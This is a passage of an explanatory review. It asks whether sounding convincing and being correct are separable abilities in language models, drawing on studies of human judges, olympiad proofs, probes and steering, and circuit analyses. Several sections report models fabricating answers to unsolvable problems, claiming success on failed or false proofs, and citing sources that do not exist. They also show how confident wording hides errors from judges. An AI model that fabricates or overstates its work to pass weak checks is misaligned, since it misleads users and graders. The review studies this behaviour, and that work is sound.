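| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers, who had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although those answers contained the most. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the faulty authoritative answers, compared with 57% of the faulty cautious ones. Technical language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors they marked.

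The researchers' own check covered only about 60 answers in each style, so the true error rates are uncertain. The instructions also changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this problem by changing only a few words. They showed each of 800 people one explanation of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Most explanations contained a planted error, and the wording was hedged ("might"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely"). People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the judgement and stated trust in the system hardly changed.

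Those percentages seem to include the explanations without a planted error, because people reported errors in an average of 58% of the flawed ones. So confident wording may have made people less willing to report any problem, rather than worse at telling good explanations from bad. The kind of error mattered more than the tone. People reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in 39% of those that skipped a necessary step. Skipped steps were also the most common error in unaltered explanations from six models.

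Confidence labels have a weaker effect than wording. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants gave answers labelled as high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for answers labelled as low-confidence. Whether an answer was correct accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy ratings.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no link between how assertive an answer sounded and a measure of the model's internal certainty (a correlation of 0.064). A confident tone was therefore little reason to trust an answer. Newer models may do better, but a reader can't assume that they do.

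Confident wording lowers d, the probability that a judge notices an error, in the earlier formula for an answer's chance of passing. It does so on any subject and without the model learning anything new, as a style should if the argument for two abilities is right.

### Imitating Daniel Dennett

Crowd workers have little time and no special knowledge. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) used better judges to test a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett and the model answered the same ten philosophical questions. For each question, participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from a set of five, the other four written by the model.

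Experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers from the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Ordinary participants did little better than chance.

The model didn't quite pass for Dennett. The experts' wrong choices were spread over the model's four answers, so on average they picked each one about 12% of the time, roughly a quarter as often as Dennett's own. Still, GPT-3, a weak model by current standards, had learned his vocabulary, themes and manner well enough to mislead people who knew his books.

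The test is much weaker evidence about correctness. Philosophical questions like these have no established correct answers, and the experts were judging who wrote an answer, not whether it was true. The model also did not reliably state what Dennett believes, which is another possible standard of correctness. Unlike judges in a Turing test, the experts couldn't ask follow-up questions. Harry Collins's answers about gravitational waves were a better test of the relation between sounding expert and being right, because the physicists could check them against the physics.

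### Mathematical proof, 2025 to 2026

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is right, and models have improved at writing proofs so quickly that published results include both failures and successes. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Leading models already matched top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number, but USAMO requires full proofs. Four experienced competitors graded the attempts. The best model scored 30%, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%.

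People who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed success. Petrov and colleagues single out two attempts by OpenAI's o3 as exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited sources that the graders couldn't find in all four of its attempts at the last problem.

Petrov and colleagues then asked three models to grade the same proofs, and gave them the marking scheme and a correct solution. All scores are out of 42.

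| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 19.5 |

o3-mini gave its highest rating to QwQ, which had earned almost nothing from the human graders. Across all 11 models, the human scores correlate at 0.65 with o4-mini's grades, but only 0.29 with Claude 3.7's and 0.18 with o3-mini's. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but ranking the models by Claude 3.7's or o3-mini's grades would have been a poor guide to which ones could prove things.

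Clear writing was an equally poor guide to correctness. The human graders found the proofs by o1-pro and o3-mini logical and easy to follow, although nearly all of them failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro presented its work badly but scored about ten times as many points. A double dissociation requires this pattern, in which one system does better on one quality and another does better on the other. However, clarity is only part of what makes a proof convincing, and the clearly written proofs did not convince these graders.

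A year later the scores were very different, with GPT-5.5 scoring 98% on the 2026 USAMO in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Some models had also become good judges. GPT-5.4's grades for three models' proofs were within a percentage point of the human scores, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 66% to a set of proofs that people scored at 47%.

The same project tested whether models would claim to prove false statements. The researchers took results from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models for a proof. A model passed if it recognized that the statement was false or admitted that it had no proof.

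| Model | Score on USAMO 2026 | False statements it declined to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, yet claimed to prove 62% of the false statements. Part of the reason is that research results are harder than olympiad problems, so the model may not have been able to tell that the statements were false. It could still have admitted that it had no proof, so this was partly a failure of propensity. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the share of false statements that the model declined to prove rose by 34 points, while the olympiad score, which was already near its maximum, rose by 3.

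By the end of 2026, AI systems had settled major open problems in mathematics. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. The work also formalized the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026). In December, Anthropic posted a proof by one of its models that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

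When the judge is a working proof checker, a wrong proof of a correctly stated theorem has essentially no chance of being accepted, however well it reads.

### Larger models or better checking

Models may have become better at proof because they grew larger, or because developers found ways to check their proofs during training. The early failures favour the second explanation, because the models that failed at USAMO in 2025 were already good at problems with numerical answers, which a program can check against an answer key. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes progress until then as concentrated on such problems, with written proofs still hard to generate and verify.

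Petrov and colleagues saw signs in the proofs that models had been trained to produce final answers. Developers often train models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. In one case, QwQ correctly derived that every even number satisfied the conditions, but then boxed only the number 2. Models also assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would always hold, which often gives the right number but is never a valid proof.

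Checking also helps after training. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, built on the same model but able to consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck, solved six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The difference is about two problems, and the council may have contributed ideas as well as criticism.

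But a model doesn't learn to produce correct outputs just because they can be checked. Lean can check any formal proof, yet in the spring of 2026 GPT-5.5 completed only 17% of a set of research-level proofs in Lean. A model has to produce some correct proofs before training can reward them, and larger models probably do so more often. Developers changed size and training together over this period, so we can't tell from public information how much of the improvement came from each.

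Open-ended tasks, which nobody can check automatically, can help compare the two explanations. If growth were the main cause of improvement, models should also have improved quickly at these tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) instead describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This fits the view that checking drives correctness, though progress on open-ended tasks is also harder to measure.

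The gap might close if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. In a 2025 conversation in Asterisk, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked Arvind Narayanan whether training on games and code might eventually transfer this way. Narayanan, who expects slower progress, agreed that this was what to watch for. Such transfer would support the convergence argument, because models would become more correct even where their judges are weak.

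### What a comparison across models can't separate

In the table of false statements, the models that wrote better olympiad proofs also made fewer false claims. A single ability could explain both results, but so could differences between developers, since those with more money and better researchers tend to improve everything at once.

Suppose first that a single ability, a, determines both scores apart from some measurement noise:

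approval = a + noise₁

correctness = a + noise₂.

Now suppose that the two abilities are separate, but that both increase with the developer's resources, r:

approval = r + persuasive skill

correctness = r + factual skill,

where the two skills vary independently of r and of each other. If a and r each have a variance of 4, and the noise and skill terms each have a variance of 1, the correlation between approval and correctness is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, in both cases. No number of additional models would tell them apart.

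A weak correlation is also ambiguous. Among models of similar quality, the variance of a might be only 0.25, and the correlation would fall to 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2, even though a single ability still determines both scores. This could partly explain why model judges and human graders agreed so little about the 2025 olympiad proofs, where most of the human scores were close to zero.

Comparing two versions of the same model removes most of the difference in resources. If Meta had published benchmark scores for both versions of Llama 4 Maverick, they would have been better evidence of whether approval can rise without correctness than the rest of the leaderboard.

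## Internal representations of knowing and of saying

A model that gives a wrong answer may still encode the right one, but its outputs alone don't show whether it does. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the right answer there and check whether the model encodes it separately from the answer it gives. If it does, the error may come from how the model turns what it encodes into words.

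### Directions and the angle between them

A linear probe has one weight for each activation, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations, the one along which the probe's score rises fastest. Two probes trained on the same activations to predict two properties give two directions, u and v. Their *cosine similarity* is

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the cosine is 0.6, a step along u raises the probe score for v by 60% as much as an equal step along v would.

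Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.25 is therefore far more than chance would produce, though it is still a small overlap. A cosine below 1 does not prove that two properties are distinct, because two probes for the same property would also differ somewhat if they were fitted to different noisy samples.

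Two probes can have directions at right angles even when their scores share a cause and usually rise and fall together. Suppose the activations are two uncorrelated numbers, x and y, with variances of 9 and 1, and the probes compute x + 2y and x − 0.5y. The cosine between their directions is 0, because 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0, but their scores correlate at 0.73 because both depend mostly on x.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by steering along it. But a strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so they also need to check what else it changes.

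### Problems that have no solution

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, applied these methods to mathematics. They gave seven models 313 solvable problems, ranging from high school to olympiad level, and 1,102 unsolvable versions, which lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. A model given an unsolvable problem can *abstain*, by saying that it has no solution, or *fabricate* an answer.

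The researchers recorded activations at 20 points spread across each written solution and trained two probes on them. The *knowledge probe* predicted whether the problem was solvable. The *verbalization probe* predicted whether the model treated the problem as solvable in its text. Another model labeled the text for this, and its labels closely matched human readers' judgments.

One problem was to count the license plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, given the added condition that the two letters are the same. Llama-3.1-8B applied only the second condition on the letters and answered 1,170. The knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable, while the verbalization probe classified the response as an attempt to solve it.

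The table gives each probe's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show how closely the two probes' scores correlated on unsolvable problems.

| Model | Knowledge probe (AUC) | Verbalization probe (AUC) | Cosine | Correlation when abstaining | Correlation when fabricating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
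| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (reasoning) | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking (reasoning) | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

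Fabricated answers differed from abstentions mainly in their verbalization scores, especially in the reasoning models. When the prompt warned that the problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verbalization probe's classification changed in 27% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, and only the knowledge probe's changed in 8% to 13%. With the warning, the models abstained more often on unsolvable problems but still rarely abstained on solvable ones. In the reasoning models, the verbalization probe's classification changed less often in the reasoning than in the final response.

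Xiros and colleagues conclude that models represent knowing and saying separately, and that fabrication comes mostly from saying. But the highest cosines, about 0.6, indicate substantial overlap. The correlations were also stronger in the larger Qwen models, with one near-tie, as one would expect if the two qualities converge as models improve. However, this compares only two sizes within one family, and Gemma, the largest model tested, had a weaker correlation than the smallest Qwen models.

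### What the knowledge probe measures

The knowledge probe learned from the dataset's labels, not the models' beliefs. It picks up any difference in activations between the altered problems and the originals, which might be the model's judgement that a problem is contradictory or just traces of an oddly placed sentence. In the license plate example, the probe's score was +0.72, which corresponds to a 67% probability that the problem is unsolvable if the scores are ordinary log-odds. But 81% of the probe's training examples were unsolvable. Unless the training examples were reweighted, the probe rated this problem less likely to be unsolvable than the average one, so the score is weak evidence that Llama knew the problem was unsolvable.

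The labels also partly guarantee the main results. An unsolvable problem has the same knowledge label whatever the prompt and whether the model abstains or fabricates, so training pushed the knowledge probe to ignore the differences that the verbalization probe was learning to detect. Suppose a network had only one belief about each problem, which changed with the prompt, and its output always matched that belief. The verbalization probe would track these changes and the knowledge probe would average over them, so the results would look much the same.

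Another advantage of the verbalization probe was that it could use text the model had already written. In DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the knowledge probe was more accurate at first, but the verbalization probe surpassed it partway through the reasoning.

Researchers can test whether a probe detects a model's own knowledge by comparing it with a probe trained on another model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model that had read the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, they did help, but closed only about 5% of the gap between the best probe using another model's activations and a perfect score.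 On mathematical questions that only one model answered correctly, they gave no advantage. Probes on mathematical problems may therefore mostly detect features of the problem that any competent model would represent.

The steering results are better evidence, because they don't depend on what the labels mean. In Qwen3-4B, steering along either direction made the model abstain more often, including on problems it could solve. Strong steering along the verbalization direction, or along both directions combined, raised its abstention rate on solvable problems from about 1% to between 60% and 80%. Xiros and colleagues largely avoided this by steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe gave a probability above 50% that the problem was unsolvable. The probe was therefore accurate enough to be useful, even if it is unclear exactly what it detected.

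With this safeguard, the combined direction worked best in Qwen3-4B and the knowledge direction alone worked best in Qwen3-30B. Changing what the larger model represented about the problem changed what it said, so the two are connected. In Gemma and Llama, steering shifted the representations but not the abstention rate. These two had the lowest cosines between the directions of the four steered models, so the directions looked most separate in the models where steering had no measurable effect on the output.

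A cleaner test would first remove the overlap between directions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) does this for two measures of a model's confidence. It splits each measure's direction into a part shared with the other direction and a part orthogonal to it, then steers the model with only the orthogonal part.

### Right answers that models don't give

Other studies compare what a probe can find with the answer a model gives. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that information about whether an answer is right is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They had models answer each question 30 times and used a probe on those tokens to choose among the answers. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. The gains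 were large when a model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one, and small when it was mostly right.

When tested on a new kind of task, the probes rarely outperformed a method that used only the model's output probabilities. They did carry over between tasks that need similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall. Networks may therefore encode several kinds of correctness, with no single "truth" direction to compare with a direction for saying.

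Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define hidden knowledge precisely in *Inside-Out*. They measure knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher score. Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs, so a method that orders five of them correctly scores 0.83. Knowledge is *hidden* to the extent that a score based on internal activations does better than any score based on output probabilities.

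The study tested three models on about 1,700 questions about facts such as who a person married or who wrote a book. The internal score was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Xiros and colleagues adapted their design from *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, in which Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, the first probe was right about 20 points more often than the models, but it had almost no advantage on tests of scientific knowledge. This pattern fits the argument for two abilities, since TruthfulQA's questions have popular wrong answers. The gap between probe and model was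 narrower in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in a 4-billion one.

Park and colleagues then adjusted the activations so that the signal for the model's choice matched the signal for the right answer. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%. When a Qwen model answered in its own words, the same method raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

These probes may partly reflect patterns in a test's correct answers. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correct answer to about half the questions is that the text doesn't give enough information to decide. Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, and the knowledge probe chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on the answer key would learn how often that option is correct, regardless of what the model represented about any particular question.

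### A misplaced threshold

A model's answers can also differ from what it knows when knowing and saying share a direction in its activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

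The researchers then looked at the *margin*, the model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The margin was always positive, so the model always answered "yes", but it was usually larger for valid conclusions. The margin alone, without the activations, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Subtracting one fixed number from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mostly by shifting the margins to centre on zero.

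In signal detection terms, the model was fairly sensitive to the facts but had a strong bias toward answering yes, like the shopping assistant after RLHF. The base model already had the same bias, so RLHF did not cause it here. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008, so most of the "hidden" knowledge was already in the output probabilities.

A threshold could also explain a medical result. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. These figures measure different things, though the paper describes the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points. If the scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, a model with that AUC would catch 45% of hazards if its threshold were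 so strict that it flagged only about one harmless case in 1,000. The paper's mechanistic methods still failed to correct the errors, so finding the information in the activations doesn't guarantee that researchers can get the model to use it.

The results of Gekhman and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because the study compared the scores of different answers to the same question, and adding a fixed number to every score doesn't change their order. These results and the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions suggest that models encode some facts that their output probabilities don't fully reflect. The evidence for hidden knowledge in reasoning is weaker. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

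### Confidence as a separate setting

Researchers can steer a model's stated confidence, which is part of what makes an answer convincing. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found one internal direction for how likely a model was to be right and another for how confident it claimed to be. In one model, the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04. Steering Mistral-7B along the confidence direction raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%.

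In that test, the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, so steering could not make an answer less accurate. When models had to solve the problem and rate their confidence together, steering them toward higher confidence reduced their accuracy, and the cosine between two similarly defined directions fell as low as −0.63. Researchers can therefore adjust stated confidence independently when the model gives it separately from its answer, but solving the problem and stating confidence interfere with each other when both occur in the same piece of writing, as they do in most answers.

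The doubt a model expresses can fail to match what it knows even without training to please people. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a model trained only to predict classical Chinese texts. As training went on, the model became better at telling real historical events from invented ones, yet it expressed more uncertainty about questions it could answer than about those it couldn't, apparently because expressing uncertainty is a rhetorical convention in those texts.

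### Answers in the style of Shakespeare

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *StyliTruth* that steering a model towards a new style often makes its answers less true, which suggests that networks don't keep style and truth entirely separate. They steered models towards the English of Shakespeare or the Chinese of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* and asked them questions from TruthfulQA. When asked which birds can add numbers as well as people can, one Shakespearean version correctly began by doubting that any could, but then said that parrots, magpies and canaries had some skill at it.

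The researchers traced the problem to *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. For each head, they calculated a style direction, the average difference between the activations for stylised and ordinary versions of the same answer. They also calculated a truth direction from pairs of true and false answers. Style and truth directions from different heads were nearly at right angles. In heads that responded strongly to both style and truth, the two directions overlapped more than in other heads, so shifting the activations towards a Shakespearean style also moved them along the truth direction.

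Their remedy removes the overlap. If s is a style direction of length 1 and t is a truth direction, they replace t with

t′ = t − (t·s)s,

which is at right angles to s. They do this for 64 style directions in each shared head, then steer along both the style directions and what remains of the truth directions. They also adjust the strength of the push at every token. The table gives results for Qwen-1.5-14B in the Chinese style.

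| Method | Answers both truthful and informative |
| --- | --- |
| No steering | 68% |
| An earlier style-steering method | 31% |
| Full method | 50% |
| Full method without removing the overlap | 32% |
| Full method with the same strength at every token | 20% |

The repair recovered about half of the loss. In the Shakespearean style, the gain was smaller, from 33% to 39%. Most of the paper's scores are exact multiples of 1/72, which suggests a test of 72 questions and a gain of four answers. Some answers that Shen and colleagues present as successes are false, including the claim that medieval scholars generally believed the Earth was flat.

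The subtraction produces a t′ at right angles to s for any two starting directions that aren't parallel, so the right angle doesn't prove that style and truth are separable. The evidence for separability is that steering along t′ still made answers more truthful, and that the method did much worse when the researchers left the overlap in. If style and truth had been a single direction, the subtraction would have left nothing to steer with. But the method also pushes the model towards truth, which shouldn't be necessary if changing style doesn't affect truthfulness.

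Removing the overlap may also remove some of the truth signal. Shen and colleagues estimate the share lost as K/d, where K is the number of style directions removed and d is the number of dimensions, and call it negligible. But each head in this model has only 128 dimensions, so by that formula, removing 64 directions would lose about half the signal in the shared heads. On balance, the repair supports partial separability, in which style and truth can be adjusted separately, but with some loss.

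Overlapping directions may not be the only cause of the damage. Strong steering garbled some of the text, which would make any answer worse. A network that predicts what an Elizabethan would write also has some reason to predict Elizabethan beliefs. The fine-tuning experiment that swapped hedged and confident tones preserved accuracy on simple tasks, perhaps because a confident tone reveals less about a writer's beliefs than Elizabethan style does.

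### Unable or not inclined

When a model's activations contain a right answer that it doesn't give, the model may have been able to give it. That is a fair description of Qwen3-0.6B's 1,200 "yes" answers, which were a failure of propensity rather than ability. The model could tell many of the valid conclusions from the invalid ones, and its answers showed this once the prompt included a few examples.

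Even when the right name never appeared in 1,000 attempts, a probe could pick it out once the researchers supplied it, much as people recognise names they can't recall. The model had the information needed to recognise the answer but seemed practically unable to produce it, which is a limit on capability. Rewarding such a model for honesty might teach it to say "I don't know", but probably not to give the name.

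Sometimes the information is missing altogether. Villuri and colleagues also had the small model follow an ant through four to six moves on a grid and judge whether a stated final position was right. The model again said yes every time, but this time the probe did little better than guessing. The probe that failed to detect faulty programs after RLHF may have failed for the same reason. All of these models gave wrong answers with no sign of doubt in their outputs.

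Separate directions for knowing and saying therefore allow a model's propensity to differ from its capability, but they don't show which one failed in a given case. They also don't show that different parts of the network compute knowing and saying, since both directions can come from the same layer, and even the same attention head. Determining whether different parts are responsible requires tracing the circuits involved.

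The verbalization probe predicts whether a model will call a problem unsolvable, which is different from whether its answer will convince a reader. A reader might find "unsolvable" more persuasive than a made-up number. A more direct test would train two probes on the same activations, one to predict whether an answer is correct and the other to predict whether a particular judge accepts it. The informative cases would be wrong answers that the judge accepts and correct answers that the judge rejects. If steering along the second probe's direction changed the judge's verdicts while the answers stayed equally correct, it would show that the network's persuasiveness can change without a change in its accuracy.

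## Circuits for fluent form and for factual reasoning

Researchers study which parts of a network support an ability by replacing some of the network's activations and checking whether the ability remains. Most of these studies compare grammar with reasoning or recall, all of which are much easier to test than persuasiveness.

### How researchers find a circuit

A *circuit* is a small part of a network, usually no more than 5% of the whole, that can perform one task on its own. Its components are attention heads and the feed-forward layers that process the information at each token. Researchers can define a circuit by these components or by the connections between them.

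Take subject–verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". Researchers find the circuit for this as follows:

1. They run the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted one that needs the opposite answer, "The key on the cabinet", and save the activations.
2. They estimate how much each connection matters by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by how sensitive the answer is to that activation.
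3. They keep the connections that matter most and run the clean prompt again, but give all the other connections their values from the corrupted prompt.
4. If the model no longer prefers "are" strongly enough, they add more connections and try again.

They score the result by its *faithfulness*,

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀),

where m is the whole model's performance, m₀ is its performance when everything is corrupted, and m_C is its performance when only the circuit gets clean values. Suppose performance is the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one. If m is 0.8, m₀ is −0.7 and m_C is 0.575, then F is 1.275 / 1.5, or 0.85.

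Setting the unwanted activations to zero would be simpler, but activations are rarely zero in normal use, so any harm might come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of that component.

### Ten tasks in five models

Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle used this method in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* to look for the division between formal and functional competence inside base models. They studied versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on five tasks of each kind:

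| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Match a verb to its subject ("The keys on the cabinet *are*") | Work out who received something ("Alice gave a bottle of water to *Bob*") |
| Match a pronoun to a name ("Maria said that *she*") | Remember which object is in which box |
| Choose "never" where grammar rules out "ever" | Remember the colour of an object in a list |
| Name a category ("Roses are a type of *flower*") | Give a war an end date later than its start date |
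| Form the plural of an invented word ("two *trults*") | Name a country's capital |

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The average size ranged from 0.71% of a model's connections for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for the coloured objects. They then compared the circuits in two main ways:

- *Intersection over union* is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.
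- *Cross-task faithfulness* is how well one task's circuit performs another task when everything outside the circuit is corrupted.

| Circuits compared | Median intersection over union | Median cross-task faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on whose circuit performs whose task |

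Two circuits of the same size with an intersection over union of 0.11 share about a fifth of their connections. That is well above chance, since two random circuits that each contain 2% of a model's connections would score about 0.01. Formal circuits shared about a quarter of their connections with one another, only slightly more than they shared with functional circuits. If these models had a single language region like the one neuroscientists describe in the brain, the formal circuits should have overlapped heavily.

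The functional tasks also used sentences, so shared sentence processing might have hidden a division between the formal and functional circuits. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle therefore added two tasks without sentences, symbolic arithmetic and repeating a random token. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, so shared sentence processing doesn't explain the overlap. Excluding the connections common to every circuit, most of which ran between feed-forward layers, only lowered the median overlap from 0.11 to 0.10.

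The two groups did separate on cross-task faithfulness. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster, and the grouping was clearer when circuits were defined by components or neurons instead of connections. The scores were still low. A typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, so each group is a set of loosely related circuits rather than a self-contained module.

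The task closest to stating a fact was naming a country's capital. It formed a small cluster with the reverse task, naming the country from its capital, separate from the other functional tasks. This suggests that giving correct answers may itself depend on several mechanisms.

### Why the two measures disagree

Intersection over union counts every shared connection equally, while cross-task faithfulness depends on what the connections do. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. If those 20 are the most important connections for both tasks, each circuit may perform the other's task fairly well. If they handle only routine steps, such as recognising the words, neither circuit will perform the other's task well.

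The difference in the circuits' sizes also limits their overlap. If the coloured-objects circuit contained the whole subject–verb circuit, their overlap would still be only 0.71/3.00, or 0.24, even though the larger circuit might perform the smaller one's task perfectly.

Cross-task faithfulness has its own weakness, because a circuit can score well on another task by leaving out components that work against the right answer. It is still more relevant here than a count of connections, since whether grammar and reasoning use separable mechanisms depends on what the shared parts contribute, which a count doesn't measure.

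### Language and arithmetic in activation space

In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) looked for a division between language and arithmetic in models' activations. They gave 700 language inputs and 300 arithmetic inputs to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To rule out simple explanations for any division, they included language questions with numerical answers, such as one about the atomic number of hydrogen, and arithmetic equations spelled out in words.

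They then trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last token. In Gemma-2 9B, the model they report in most detail, the classifier separated language from arithmetic with 100% accuracy on new examples at every layer after the embedding layer.

The classifier's perfect accuracy in separating language from arithmetic doesn't show that this distinction is special, because the classifier also perfectly separated general texts from questions with numerical answers, and equations written in digits from equations written in words. Activations carry so much information that a classifier can probably separate almost any two consistently different kinds of text.

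School word problems, which need both skills, always fell on the language side and formed a separate cluster. Kisako and colleagues infer that models have many arithmetic regions for different formats, but inputs in different regions could pass through the same arithmetic components. The researchers only observed activations, and they say an intervention that damages fluency alone or reasoning alone would provide stronger evidence.

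### Disabling the neurons for language

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues had tried such an intervention in 2024 with a method borrowed from brain imaging. They picked the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of nonwords, set them to zero, and found that performance fell. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle object that this method tends to select a few neurons with activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Models depend heavily on these neurons, so zeroing them would impair performance on everything.

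Later results support their caution. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to find units for mathematics and for reasoning about other people's minds. Disabling the mathematics units often harmed reasoning about minds more than disabling the units selected for that task. Disabling too many units also makes the results harder to interpret. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar lowered scores by 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for random units. At 5% of units, the drops were 15.2% and 12.7%, so most of the damage was no longer specific to the grammar units.

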